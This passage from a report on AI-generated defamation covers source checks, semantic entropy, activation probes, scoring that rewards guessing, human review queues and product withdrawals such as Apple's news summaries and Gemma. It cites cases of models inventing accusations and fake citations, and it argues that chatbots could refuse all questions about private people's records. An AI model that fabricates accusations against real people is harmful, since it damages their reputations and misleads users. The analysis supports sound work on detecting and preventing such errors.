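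Little-known people remain the hardest for software to identify. *Evaluation of LLMs on Long-tail Entity Linking in Historical Documents* (2025) reports that one of the leading tools identified only about 15 per cent of the lesser-known entities in its documents. An AI agent in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) mostly declined to judge obscure or shared names, and its few errors mostly involved namesakes. An answer service should also decline to judge when an accusation involves such a name.

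Two models can also agree on a wrong answer. In *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), two Claude models confidently agreed that each of seven pairs of researchers' names belonged to one person. They were right about six, but the seventh pair was two Korean researchers with the same surname and overlapping co-authors. Models could similarly confuse a father and son with the same name and address, whose ages might be the only way to tell them apart.

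A checking model can also confuse what it learned in training with what is on the page. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) slightly altered the names of public figures, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 took 66 per cent of the altered names for the famous person. This is helpful when a user has mistyped a name, but dangerous when the altered spelling is someone else's name.

### What a matching page cannot prove

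Checking a claim against a page shows only whether the page contains it, so an answer that repeats the disgruntled customer's false post about a dentist will pass. AI research agents, which are more elaborate systems, can also be misled. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) describes 5,933 pieces of credible-looking but misleading material and finds that these agents could adopt the material's false conclusions in their reports.

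Requiring several sources helps only if they are independent. Ten websites that copied the customer's post are still one source, so Hobbs and Hinson's system counts evidence with a common origin only once. Somebody also has to decide which sites are reliable enough to support an accusation, because comparing texts cannot establish that.

Software can miss exaggerations because they keep most of the source's words. "A court found that he committed fraud" closely resembles "a court declined to find that he committed fraud". The usual labels make this worse, since they have no category for partial support. Carefully splitting the answer into separate claims helps in Grybniak's case, because "the SEC alleged fraud" passes while "a federal court found fraud" should fail.

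Some claims have no page behind them because the model wrote them from memory. Agnoli and colleagues found that 20.8 per cent of the statements in health overviews were factual claims without any citation. The service can search for evidence afterwards, as SAFE does, or delete such claims. (Checks based on the model's own uncertainty need no source at all.)

### A stricter rule for accusations

A service can hold some claims to a stricter standard than others. It could tolerate some doubt about when a clinic opened, but show a serious accusation against a named person only if a reliable source explicitly accuses that person. It would remove the accusation if the source didn't contain it or might be about someone else.

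This rule would have stopped most of the false accusations described so far. No source contained the accusations against Jonathan Turley and the Munich publishers, and a proper identity check should have kept another man's convictions out of the overview about Ashley MacIsaac. The rule would not stop a false accusation that a normally reliable newspaper had published.

The success of such a check also depends on the verifier. Hobbs and Hinson designed their system to count a contradiction only when two models agree, which reduces false alarms but lets more unsupported claims through. For accusations, a service might instead require two models to agree that the source supports the claim.

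Even with the existing settings, the rule would remove many true statements. If draft answers contained 10,000 accusations, 100 of them fabricated and the rest well sourced, then at the benchmark's average rates the check would remove 77 fabricated accusations and about 1,800 sourced ones, or 23 sourced for every fabricated one. Many of the sourced ones would be fair paraphrases, which Hobbs and Hinson's system often rejected. The service could recover some of them by rewording them to stay closer to the source and checking again.

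The rule itself would cause other losses, however good the verifier became. Victims sometimes describe real misconduct on their own websites years before a newspaper investigates. In countries where the government controls the press, the only accurate reports about an official may come from small exile sites that no list of reliable sources includes. Some true accusations also require combining pages, for instance when a court report describes "the town's former mayor" and another page gives the mayor's name.

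The rule would also protect people unevenly. A short court report with a name, an age and a town may be enough to identify someone called Ellen Varnley, but not someone called John Smith. Answers would therefore omit more real convictions of people with common names, even when the person is a builder whom a householder is about to hire.

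## Can a model's uncertainty reveal an invented claim?

When a chatbot answers from memory, there is no source to check its claims against, but software can measure the model's uncertainty. If the training data contained little about a person, the model often spreads its probabilities over many possible answers. Software can measure that spread before anyone reads the claim, and the service can then decline to answer, or to make a particular claim, because it lacks adequate grounds, which is called abstention.

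### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong because Kalai was born in autumn.

The researchers, most of them at OpenAI, trace such inventions to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate text. Sentences about birthdays nearly always contain a date, so a good imitation contains one too, even for a person whose birthday never appeared in the data. For facts that follow no pattern, they prove that the error rate after this stage is almost certainly at least

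*s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

Here *s* is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, *E* is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday) and *N* is the number of training examples. The last term, *δ*, measures how badly the model's probabilities match the data and is usually small at this stage. If *s* is 20 per cent and *N* is a billion, the two middle terms come to about half a percentage point each. The model should then get at least 19 per cent of birthdays wrong, less *δ*.

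Facts that appear only once matter because, as Alan Turing proposed, their share of a sample is a good estimate of how much the sample has missed. A disciplinary finding against a small-town solicitor, reported in one local newspaper, is probably such a fact. The theorem does not strictly cover it, because the proof assumes that every possible answer is equally likely to be right, which is roughly true of birthdays but not of misconduct.

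Later training could teach the model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't because developers compare models on tests that score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer. Nine of the ten influential tests they reviewed gave no credit for abstaining.

Suppose a model has a 30 per cent chance of correctly stating why the solicitor lost her licence. If the test counts only correct answers, a guess earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns none, so the model should guess. The same would be true if its chance were 1 per cent. Now suppose the test deducts *L* points for a wrong answer. A guess with probability *p* of being right then earns *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) points on average. If *L* is 1, the guess about the solicitor earns 0.3 − 0.7, or −0.4, points on average, so abstaining is better.

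A guess raises the expected score only if *p*, the probability that it is correct, is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*), where *L* is the penalty for a wrong answer. That threshold is 50 per cent for a penalty of one point, 75 per cent for three and 90 per cent for nine. Someone who thought a false accusation 99 times as bad as a correct answer is good would want the model to answer only when its probability of being correct was above 99 per cent.

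*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later journal version, illustrates the problem with two OpenAI models and a test of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 20.6 per cent correctly and 76.8 per cent wrongly. GPT-5-mini declined most questions, answering 16.0 per cent correctly and 20.8 per cent wrongly. O4-mini scores higher on accuracy alone, but if each wrong answer loses one point, it scores about −56 per 100 questions, against −5 for GPT-5-mini.

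When the instructions told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8 per cent right and o4-mini got 20.2 per cent, so GPT-5-mini had not simply learned less. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test about people, places and other entities, found a similar pattern with Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Each described 38.8 per cent of the entities correctly, but Llama was wrong on 30 per cent and Gemma on nearly 59 per cent, because Llama abstained far more often. Abstention also leaves questions unanswered, and GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of those in the benchmark. *KGHaluBench* recommends that a model which declines should at least suggest where to look.

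The incentive argument is plausible, but it doesn't show how much of today's guessing comes from the tests. Nobody in these studies changed the scoring during a model's development and measured the effect. Explaining the scoring to finished models had a limited effect. Kalai and colleagues tried this in February 2026 with four leading models of the time, and with penalties of three or nine points, all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

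### How much current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, made the same complaint about scoring when it launched its AA-Omniscience test in November 2025. It reported that all but three models were then more likely to answer a difficult question wrongly than correctly (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The current version of the test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, deducts a point for each wrong answer and nothing for declining to answer.

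It also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by all questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined. These are the rates for four leading models in autumn 2026. "Effort" is the setting that controls how much computation a model uses before answering.

| Model | Effort | Guessed wrongly when it lacked the right answer |
|---|---|---|
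| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

The Gemini figures are on the test's page. The firm published the other two in its posts *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026).

A model can have a low rate without having learned more. Claude Opus 5.5 had a net score of 48 (correct answers minus wrong ones per 100 questions), and Gemini 4 Carbon had 54. Combined with the rates in the table, those scores imply that Claude answered about 65 per cent correctly and 17 per cent wrongly, while Gemini answered about 59 per cent correctly and 5 per cent wrongly. Claude therefore ranks higher on accuracy, even though it gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

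None of these rates measures accusations against people. The questions cover business, law, health, software, science and the humanities, and *AA-Omniscience* (2025) explains that the test measures recall without search tools, which many answer services use. A model may also be more or less careful about a crime than about a tax rule, and the test cannot show which. The results therefore do not show that 4 per cent of Gemini's accusations are false, or 59 per cent of ChatGPT's. They do show that the tendency to guess varies greatly among models of roughly the same generation.

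### Asking more than once

DeepSeek gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday, all of them wrong. Consistency checks look for this kind of disagreement. SelfCheckGPT, an early example published by Manakul, Liusie and Gales in 2023, draws several answers from the same model and checks whether they support each sentence of the original answer. It needs no outside database and no access to the model's internal workings.

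Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measured how much a model's answers to the same question disagree. Their software first groups the answers by meaning, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" differ only in wording. Two answers belong together if each implies the other. "Convicted of fraud" implies a charge, but "charged with fraud" does not imply a conviction, so those two should be in separate groups.

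If *p* is the probability of a group, the semantic entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*

where the sum runs over all the groups. The simplest version estimates *p* as the group's share of the samples. Suppose that the software asks ten times why the solicitor lost her licence and gets these answers:

| Reason given | Samples | *p* | −*p* ln *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance fraud | 4 | 0.4 | 0.367 |
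| Stealing from clients | 3 | 0.3 | 0.361 |
| Missing court deadlines | 2 | 0.2 | 0.322 |
| A drink-driving conviction | 1 | 0.1 | 0.230 |
| **Total** | **10** | **1.0** | **1.28** |

The entropy is 1.28 nats, the unit for entropy calculated with natural logarithms. It would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning and 2.30 if each had a different meaning. A service has to choose the entropy above which it drops the claim.

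Fewer samples require less computation but catch fewer invented claims. If the proportions in the table were the model's true probabilities, two samples would agree 30 per cent of the time (0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01), and in those cases the accusation would get through. Four samples would all agree only 3.5 per cent of the time.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on six small open models and five sets of questions, drawing ten samples per question. They measured it by AUROC, the chance that the method rates a randomly chosen correct answer as more certain than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, so it put about one pair in five in the wrong order. A measure that also counted variation in wording scored 0.691.

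The researchers also had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. The software split the biographies into 150 claims, wrote questions that each claim might answer, and sampled three new answers to each question. This method detected false claims better than simply asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. Users often check an answer by asking "are you sure?", and this result is some evidence against relying on that.

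The software has to write those questions carefully. "Why did she lose her licence?" presupposes that she lost it. The ten answers in the table disagree about the reason but agree that she lost her licence, so a service that deleted only the reason would leave the more damaging claim in place. A question such as "Has she ever faced disciplinary action?" tests the accusation itself. But it has few possible answers, so two random guesses would often agree, and the check needs more samples.

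Kalai and colleagues ran a simpler check on more recent models. Each model answered a question twice, judged whether its two answers were consistent, and abstained if they weren't. The figures for wrong answers in this table are the accuracy minus the published score that deducts one point for each wrong answer.

| Model | Correct without check | Correct with check | Wrong without check | Wrong with check |
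|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

For the first three models, the check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers, which is a lot for such a crude method. It also removed 14 per cent of the correct answers from Gemini and GPT-5 and about 27 per cent from Grok. It helped Claude least. Accuracy fell for every model, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would leave the check out.

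### Reading the model's internal activations

While a model processes text, each of its layers computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether a statement is false. The probe uses activations the model has already computed, so the service does not have to ask the model again.

*Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) surveys this work. One study it cites found directions in a model's activations that indicate whether the model has learned about a named entity. Another found that models drift from a supplied document when they attend to the words they have just written instead of the document. This finding could help answer services identify where a summary departs from its source.

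However, a familiar name does not guarantee that a claim about the person is true. A model that has learned a lot about Ashley MacIsaac's music may have learned nothing about whether he has a criminal record. It can also confuse an obscure person with a famous namesake. In either case, the probe would classify the name as known, and the accusation would still be false.

Early probes were not very reliable. Farquhar and colleagues trained one on the final activations of their models, and it scored 0.687, well below semantic entropy. It did even worse on kinds of questions it had not been trained on, which is a serious problem for a service that receives questions on any subject. The cross-layer paper proposes reading activations from all the layers together, whereas earlier probes used selected points.

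*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) got much better results by narrowing the task. Its probes classify each entity in an answer, such as a name or a date, as supported or hallucinated while the model is still writing. On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, the probes scored 0.90 and semantic entropy scored 0.71. The researchers trained a separate probe for each model on that model's own answers. They tested the probes on 2,000 long-form prompts, and on medical conversations and mathematics that were not in the training data.

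The number of false alarms from a probe with an AUROC of 0.90 depends on the threshold the service chooses. A stricter threshold catches more inventions but also deletes more true names. Checking entities also misses part of an accusation. Jonathan Turley, Alaska and *The Washington Post* all exist, and the probe would not check the word "groped" because it is not an entity. A good probe might have flagged the non-existent article that ChatGPT cited, which would have been reason enough to hold back the sentence. But if an answer falsely accused a real person of a crime in a real town, without a citation or a date, such a probe could have little to flag.

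Only someone with access to a model's activations can run a probe. Google has that access for Gemini, but an outside auditor usually does not. Anyone with an account, however, can ask the model the same question ten times.

### Errors that look certain

All these methods rely on signs that the model lacks knowledge, but a model can make a false claim without showing any. Farquhar and colleagues limit their method to what they call confabulations, meaning errors that change with irrelevant details such as the random choice of words. If many pages in the training data repeat a false rumour about a politician, the model will repeat it ten times out of ten, and the entropy will be 0, as it would be if the model were asked for the capital of France.

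Retrieval can produce the same false certainty from a single page. Once a service has fetched the disgruntled customer's post about the dentist, every sample is based on it and contains the accusation of fraud. The overviews about the Munich publisher varied in wording and detail over three weeks but kept the main accusation, so a consistency check would probably have passed them. The published scores give little guidance on retrieval. Farquhar and colleagues withheld the reference passages from their models because models that had them made too few mistakes to study.

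A service could repeat the search for each sample, or give each sample only some of the pages. If the accusation disappeared whenever one page was missing, that would show the accusation depended on that page, but not whether the page was reliable.

The opposite mistake is to suppress a true claim. If a tribunal really did strike off the solicitor in 2014 for insurance fraud, and one newspaper reported it, the model might give the correct reason in four samples out of ten and something else in the other six. The entropy would again be 1.28 nats, as in the invented case. Further sampling would not distinguish the two cases, but checking for the newspaper report would.

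Answers that differ only in precision can also cause false alarms. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others just 1998, and the software treated the difference as uncertainty. A claim about a conviction could be wrongly flagged for the same reason if some answers dated it to 2014 and others to March 2014.

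### How the costs compare

Kalai and colleagues spent $2,778.56 on their main experiment, which tested four models on 4,326 questions with five ways of describing the scoring. That is about 3 cents per question for each model and scoring description, and it covered two answers, a judgement of their consistency, and the grading. The source check in the earlier illustration cost about 1.2 cents for an overview with 13 claims. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because most of the 3 cents paid for expensive models to reason at length, and a service has to pay for one of the two answers anyway.

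Checking a long answer this way takes many model runs. With one question per claim and three new answers to each question, 13 claims require 13 questions and 39 answers, or 52 runs. Grouping the answers by meaning adds more work. For ten answers, it takes 18 judgements of whether one answer implies another if they all agree, and can take 90 if they all differ. Checking the 13 claims against sources takes about 13 comparisons, once the service has the pages.

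If Google sampled only the overviews that accuse a named person, a single 3-cent check on each would cost about $57,000 a day, compared with $23,000 for the source check in the earlier illustration. A probe would be far cheaper to run than either, but its developers have to collect labelled answers and retrain it for every new model.

The two checks also seem to remove similar numbers of sound accusations. In the earlier example, the source check removed 77 of the 100 fabricated accusations and about 1,800 sound ones. At the rates it achieved with GPT-5, the two-answer check would remove 68 fabricated accusations and about 1,400 sound ones. Those rates come from trivia questions and may be too optimistic. True accusations against little-known people are the sort of fact that a model has seen only once, so the check would probably remove a larger share of them.

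The best argument for using both kinds of check is that they miss different things. A probe or a second sample can catch an invented crime in an answer that has no sources. A source check can confirm the solicitor's true but obscure record, even though the model gives it only four times in ten.

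## Which answers should a person review or the service withhold?

When an automatic check flags a suspicious claim, someone still has to decide whether to delete the claim, withhold the whole answer or pass it to an employee. Employees could never read all of the 1.9 billion AI Overviews a day in the earlier illustration, so a company has to choose which ones they should review.

### Choosing by topic or by severity

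Google already withholds AI overviews on some topics. Its *AI Overviews and AI Mode in Search* (2025) says it aims to prevent them on "highly sensitive, explicit or dangerous topics". The version Google published two months earlier also said that overviews might not appear for breaking stories, but the newer one omits this.

Measurements only partly fit the policy. Xu and colleagues ran trending American searches in spring 2026 and found that overviews appeared for 13.7 per cent of them overall, but for 7.5 per cent of those about politics and 9.6 per cent of those about law and government. Overviews appeared for 26.6 per cent of health searches, although health is also a sensitive topic. The Australian research centre ADM+S analysed more than 17,000 search results from 2025 and concluded that Google's practice on news was more complex than its stated policy.

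Topic is also a poor guide to harm. Ashley MacIsaac is a musician, and searches about entertainment produced overviews only slightly more often than average. The form of the question mattered more to whether an overview appeared. Of 87 searches that began with "has", 70 produced one. Those searches covered many subjects, but an employer might well use the same form to ask whether an applicant has a conviction.

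To select answers by severity, a service checks the draft answer instead of the query. A filter searches the draft for an identifiable person together with an allegation of crime, sexual misconduct, fraud or similar wrongdoing. The date when Ellen Varnley, the invented physiotherapist, opened her clinic would go straight to the user, but the claim that she received a suspended sentence would not. The filter can't rely on names alone, because "the head teacher of the village school" also identifies someone. Accusations then go through the automatic checks on sources and uncertainty, and the service handles doubtful ones more strictly, which may include sending them to a human reviewer.

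Language models can apply such a rule, but they struggle with long rulebooks. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) gave models conversations with written policies of about 20 rules each and asked which rules the conversation broke. GPT-5.5, the best model they tested, identified exactly the right set in 54.0 per cent of cases when each rule applied independently, but in only 35.3 per cent when some rules had exceptions or extra conditions.

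Getting a whole set right is hard. If errors on different rules were independent, 54 per cent would mean about 97 per cent accuracy on each rule. Still, the drop is a good reason to keep the selection rule short and its exceptions few. Filters also have a mixed record outside benchmarks. In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested existing filters on publicly reported AI incidents and found a significant gap in protection.

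### How long the queue would be

Suppose that one overview in 1,000 accuses an identifiable person of serious wrongdoing, which makes 1.9 million accusations a day, and that 1 per cent of these, or 19,000, are false. Suppose also that the automatic check flags 90 per cent of the false accusations and 5 per cent of the true ones. (All of these rates are assumptions.)

The check would then flag 17,100 false accusations and 94,050 true ones, about 111,000 answers in total. It would be right about 15 per cent of the answers it flagged and would miss 1,900 false accusations. At five minutes per flagged answer, reviewing them would take about 9,260 hours a day, the work of roughly 1,160 people on eight-hour days.

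The result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate, the share of true accusations that the check wrongly flags. This table varies that rate and keeps the other assumptions the same.

| False-alarm rate | Flagged answers a day | Flags that are right | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 35,900 | 48% | 370 |
| 5% | 111,000 | 15% | 1,160 |
| 18% | 356,000 | 5% | 3,700 |

The last row uses the average false-alarm rate of Hobbs and Hinson's verifier on its benchmark. The verifier caught only 77 per cent of unsupported claims, so the assumed 90 per cent is generous.

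True accusations outnumber false ones by 99 to 1 in this example, so each extra percentage point of false alarms adds about 18,800 answers to the queue and requires nearly 200 more reviewers. Catching every false accusation, instead of 90 per cent of them, would add only 1,900 answers and 20 reviewers. A company that wants to save money should therefore work on false alarms first. Making the check less sensitive would shorten the queue but let more falsehoods through.

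The filter that flags accusations for checking will also miss some. If it missed one in ten, 1,900 false accusations would never reach the check, and the total getting through would rise from 1,900 to about 3,600.

Selecting which answers to review also helps reviewers do their job well. Naito cites evidence that when errors are rare, people check less and miss a larger share of them. In the earlier example, a reviewer of ordinary answers saw one false accusation in 104 working days. A reviewer of the flagged queue would handle 96 answers a day, about 15 of them false, which is enough to keep the reviewer alert.

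### What to show in the meantime

Users expect an answer in seconds, but even a prompt reviewer needs minutes, and the wait would often be much longer. If the 1,160 reviewers worked in three equal shifts, they could handle about 4,600 answers an hour, the same as the average number arriving. If a scandal doubled that number for one hour, they would never clear the backlog. With 20 per cent more staff, they would need five hours.

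A search engine can show its ordinary links while an AI answer awaits review. Google says AI Mode generally shows links instead when confidence in the quality of an AI answer is not high. The user loses little except convenience. The links may still include a false post about a dentist, but the reader can at least see that an angry customer wrote it.

Removing only the accusation from an answer suits questions that weren't about wrongdoing. It works badly when the user asked about wrongdoing directly. A householder who asks whether a builder has been convicted of fraud, and receives only a description of the builder's work, may conclude that there was no conviction. The service would have to tell the user that it doesn't answer such questions.

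A chatbot with no list of results may have to refuse to answer. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports a pre-release test of this on an openly released family of language models. The models refused the vast majority of requests for information about private people. When a question falsely assumed that someone faced a lawsuit, they almost always rejected the premise, except in a language with little training text. The developers released the models anyway because the models did better than other common open models. Refusals varied a lot between names and languages, so a company that tests only in English could easily overestimate how well its chatbot protects people.

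Refusing can also harm the person it should protect. If a chatbot refuses only when its draft answer contains an accusation, an employer who knows this can infer from a refusal that there was one. Refusing every question about a private person's criminal record would be fairer.

The service could also reuse approved answers for repeated questions. If half of the flagged answers repeated earlier ones, about 580 reviewers could manage the queue. Stored answers would need an expiry date, because one saying that a person was "charged with fraud" would become misleading after an acquittal. If a reviewer approved an answer with a mistake, everyone who later received that answer would see the mistake too.

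Reusing approved answers works for short searches such as a person's name, but not for individually worded chats. Google found in early testing that AI Mode queries were twice as long as ordinary searches, and AI Mode carries over context from earlier questions. Someone might ask about treatment for a bad knee, mention a tight budget and then ask, "So should I trust Ellen Varnley?" Probably nobody else will have that conversation, so the service would have no approved answer to reuse. It could instead store the reviewer's verdict on a claim about her, but software would have to recognise the claim in new wording and match it to the right Ellen Varnley.

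### What the reviewer should see

A reviewer checking an accusation against a named person needs to see its exact wording and the passage that is supposed to support it, with the passage's date and publisher. The reviewer should also see a list of other people with the same name, with their ages, towns and occupations, because the passage may be about one of them. The reviewer needs the authority to block the answer and an "I can't tell" option, which should also block it.

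An experiment at Google DeepMind suggests that adding the software's own verdict is often a mistake. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) used 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. An AI fact-checker searched the web and rated each sentence 50 times. Its verdict was the most common rating, and its confidence was the share of ratings that agreed. The researchers used the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62 per cent and a majority vote of people for the other 280 sentences.

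| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Individual people | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of people | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with people judging doubtful sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people shown the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

The evidence, which consisted of search results and quotations from web pages, helped people when the AI's verdict was right and did not hurt them when the verdict was wrong. When the researchers also showed the verdict with the AI's reasoning or confidence, people did worse on the AI's mistakes than they had without any help. This is another case of automation bias, and it occurred even though the screen warned people that the information could be misleading.

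The best display can change as reviewers gain experience. In a later round, the same pool of people had become more accurate. Showing them the evidence no longer helped, and showing them the verdict with reasoning and confidence made them less accurate overall. So a company would have to keep testing its review screen after launch.

The study also shows the limits of sending people only the doubtful cases. The published rates imply that the AI misjudged about 236 sentences and was confident in 125 of those judgments, which people never reviewed in the combined system. For serious accusations, a company should therefore also have people review a few that the software rates as safe.

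Raters who saw the evidence took about four minutes to judge each sentence, so it is reasonable to assume five minutes per accusation. But they were online workers without special training in fact-checking, and they judged ordinary sentences. Telling apart two people with the same name might take longer.

### What reviewers add

Individual raters who were given the evidence judged 75.1 per cent of the doubtful sentences correctly, and the majority vote of about five raters was correct 84.5 per cent of the time. If the raters' mistakes had been independent, the majority would have been correct about 90 per cent of the time, so people tend to misjudge the same sentences.

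Suppose reviewers judged the flagged accusations equally well, whether the accusations were true or false. The table compares review with simpler policies.

| Policy | False accusations shown a day | True accusations withheld a day | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show everything | 19,000 | 0 | 0 |
| One reviewer judges each flagged answer | 6,160 | 23,400 | 1,160 |
| Five reviewers vote on each flagged answer | 4,550 | 14,600 | 5,800 |
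| Withhold every flagged answer | 1,900 | 94,050 | 0 |
| Withhold every accusation | 0 | 1,881,000 | 0 |

Users see more false accusations when people review the answers that the check flags than when the service withholds them all. Reviewers can only release answers that the software would otherwise have withheld, and they release some false ones by mistake. The benefit of review is that they also release true ones.

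With one reviewer per answer, the service would release about 17 true accusations for every false one. Even ignoring reviewers' pay, review is then worthwhile only if showing a false accusation is less than 17 times as bad as withholding a true one. Five reviewers per answer would raise the ratio to 30, and a single reviewer who was right 95 per cent of the time would raise it to about 104. Better reviewers therefore improve the ratio much more than additional ones, and a company that can't afford good reviewers should probably withhold the flagged answers automatically.

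### The people who do this work

Google already relies on many contractors to rate AI answers. The Nation (2025) reports an estimate, from someone who works with some of them, of up to 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten contracting firms. The real number isn't public, but if the estimate is right, a queue that needed 1,160 reviewers would take about a tenth of that workforce. However, these workers mostly rate answers to help improve the models, which is a different job from approving answers before users see them.

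Reviewers' reported working conditions are poorly suited to careful checking. Slashdot's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions* quotes a *Guardian* report in which ten workers described isolation and ever tighter deadlines. Contractors who trained Google's AI through Uber expected 20 to 40 hours of work a week, but some got none, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. A company would struggle to keep skilled reviewers on those terms, or to have enough available when a scandal breaks.

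Reviewers' instructions matter as much as their hours. The guidelines for people who rated Bard, the chatbot that Google later renamed Gemini, included the line "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* reports that in one example they had to judge dosage advice for a blood pressure drug. Skipping a rigorous fact check may be acceptable if the aim is to learn which of two answers users would prefer, but a reviewer with the same instructions could not responsibly approve a claim that someone had committed fraud.

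These accounts come mainly from dissatisfied workers, and they don't measure how many errors the conditions caused. But they are consistent with evidence from patent offices, where examiners with less time approved weaker patents. A company that wants reviewers to check answers carefully should pay them for their time instead of the number of answers they clear, and should not penalise them for blocking answers.

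### Switching off a whole function

Sometimes a company withdraws an entire feature instead of judging answers one by one. Apple did this in January 2025 with its AI summaries of news alerts on iPhones. The BBC had complained in December 2024 about a summary that appeared to come from the BBC and falsely stated that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. According to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*, Apple first promised to make the AI's role clearer, then disabled the summaries for all news and entertainment apps.

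The software update Apple released on 27 January described AI notification summaries for news apps as "temporarily unavailable", according to MacRumors' *Apple Releases iOS 18.3 With Visual Intelligence and Notification Summary Improvements* (2025). The summaries returned in iOS 26, according to 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new*. A test version asked users to opt in and warned them in red that summarising might change a headline's meaning, according to 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps*. Users could also report concerns, but otherwise had to check the summaries themselves.

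Google's withdrawal of Gemma was narrower. Developers can download the Gemma family of models, and people could also try it on Google's AI Studio website. When someone asked whether US senator Marsha Blackburn had been accused of rape, Gemma invented an accusation and links to fake news articles. After Blackburn complained to Google, the company announced on 31 October 2025 that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio because non-developers had been asking it factual questions, a use the company had never intended. VentureBeat noted that developers could still connect their own programs to the model.

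Blackburn objected that this did not contain the problem, because developers had already built copies into their own applications. The Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025) reports more than 200 million downloads. She was right that closing a website does not remove copies already downloaded. She also argued that Google could have prevented the accusation, because its main model, Gemini, did not repeat it when asked the same question. That is evidence that better safeguards were possible, but one correct answer does not show that Gemini was reliable. By April 2026, two newer Gemma models were available in AI Studio, according to The Next Web (2026).

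Switching off a function stops errors that no check would have caught, so it makes sense when a product fails often or nobody knows why it fails. It is far too broad a response to an error that affects one answer in 100,000. If a company switches off too little, however, the error can return in another form. In January 2026 Google removed AI Overviews for two questions about the normal range of liver tests after *The Guardian* reported misleading answers. Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* (2026) confirmed the removal. *The Guardian* found that similar searches, such as "lft reference range", could still produce overviews. Checks a few hours later found none for these variations, but Google still offered to answer the questions in AI Mode, according to the news site Storyboard18.

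### True accusations against powerful people

Withholding accusations can also hide true ones, which matters most when the accused person is powerful. If a minister took bribes, voters need to know. The minister has good reason to complain about an answer that includes the accusation, but voters who never see the answer do not know that it was withheld. Companies will therefore hear much more about accusations they show than about those they withhold. Both Apple and Google acted after complaints from people or organisations with a large audience.

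Uneven withholding can also look like political favour, whatever the reason for it. Lubin reported that when *The Independent* searched for "is trump in cognitive decline", Google displayed a message that no AI Overview was available, but it provided one for the same question about Joe Biden. A few searches cannot show why the results differed, and the question concerned health, not wrongdoing.

On the other side, *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (2024) argues that AI models endanger ordinary people, whom conventional media are less likely to defame. A private person can lose a job over a false accusation and, unlike a minister, may have no way to reply in public. Few strangers need to know about a true accusation against a private person, while one against a minister may matter to millions.

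Given this difference, a service could automatically withhold doubtful accusations against private people and send those against officials and large companies to its best reviewers. This would shorten the queue and let reviewers focus on cases where wrongly withholding a report does the most damage. The rule would still fail a householder who needs to know about a builder's real fraud conviction, and someone would have to decide how prominent a local councillor or well-known surgeon must be for a reviewer to see accusations against them.

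Reusing a reviewer's decision makes a mistake about a public figure more harmful. If a million people ask about the minister and the check wrongly flags 5 per cent of the answers, 950,000 people still read the true report, but nobody does if the service stores one reviewer's mistaken decision to block it. A second reviewer should therefore confirm any stored block on an accusation against an official. Meanwhile, a search service can keep the newspaper's report at the top of its links, so that readers can still find the accusation from a publisher that takes responsibility for it.

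## What can testing and sampling reveal?

A company can test its system before release and examine samples of the answers it shows afterwards to learn how often the service still makes false accusations despite checks on individual answers. Those checks do not measure the overall rate. Outsiders can also audit the service by sending it their own questions and checking the replies.

### Testing for defamation before release

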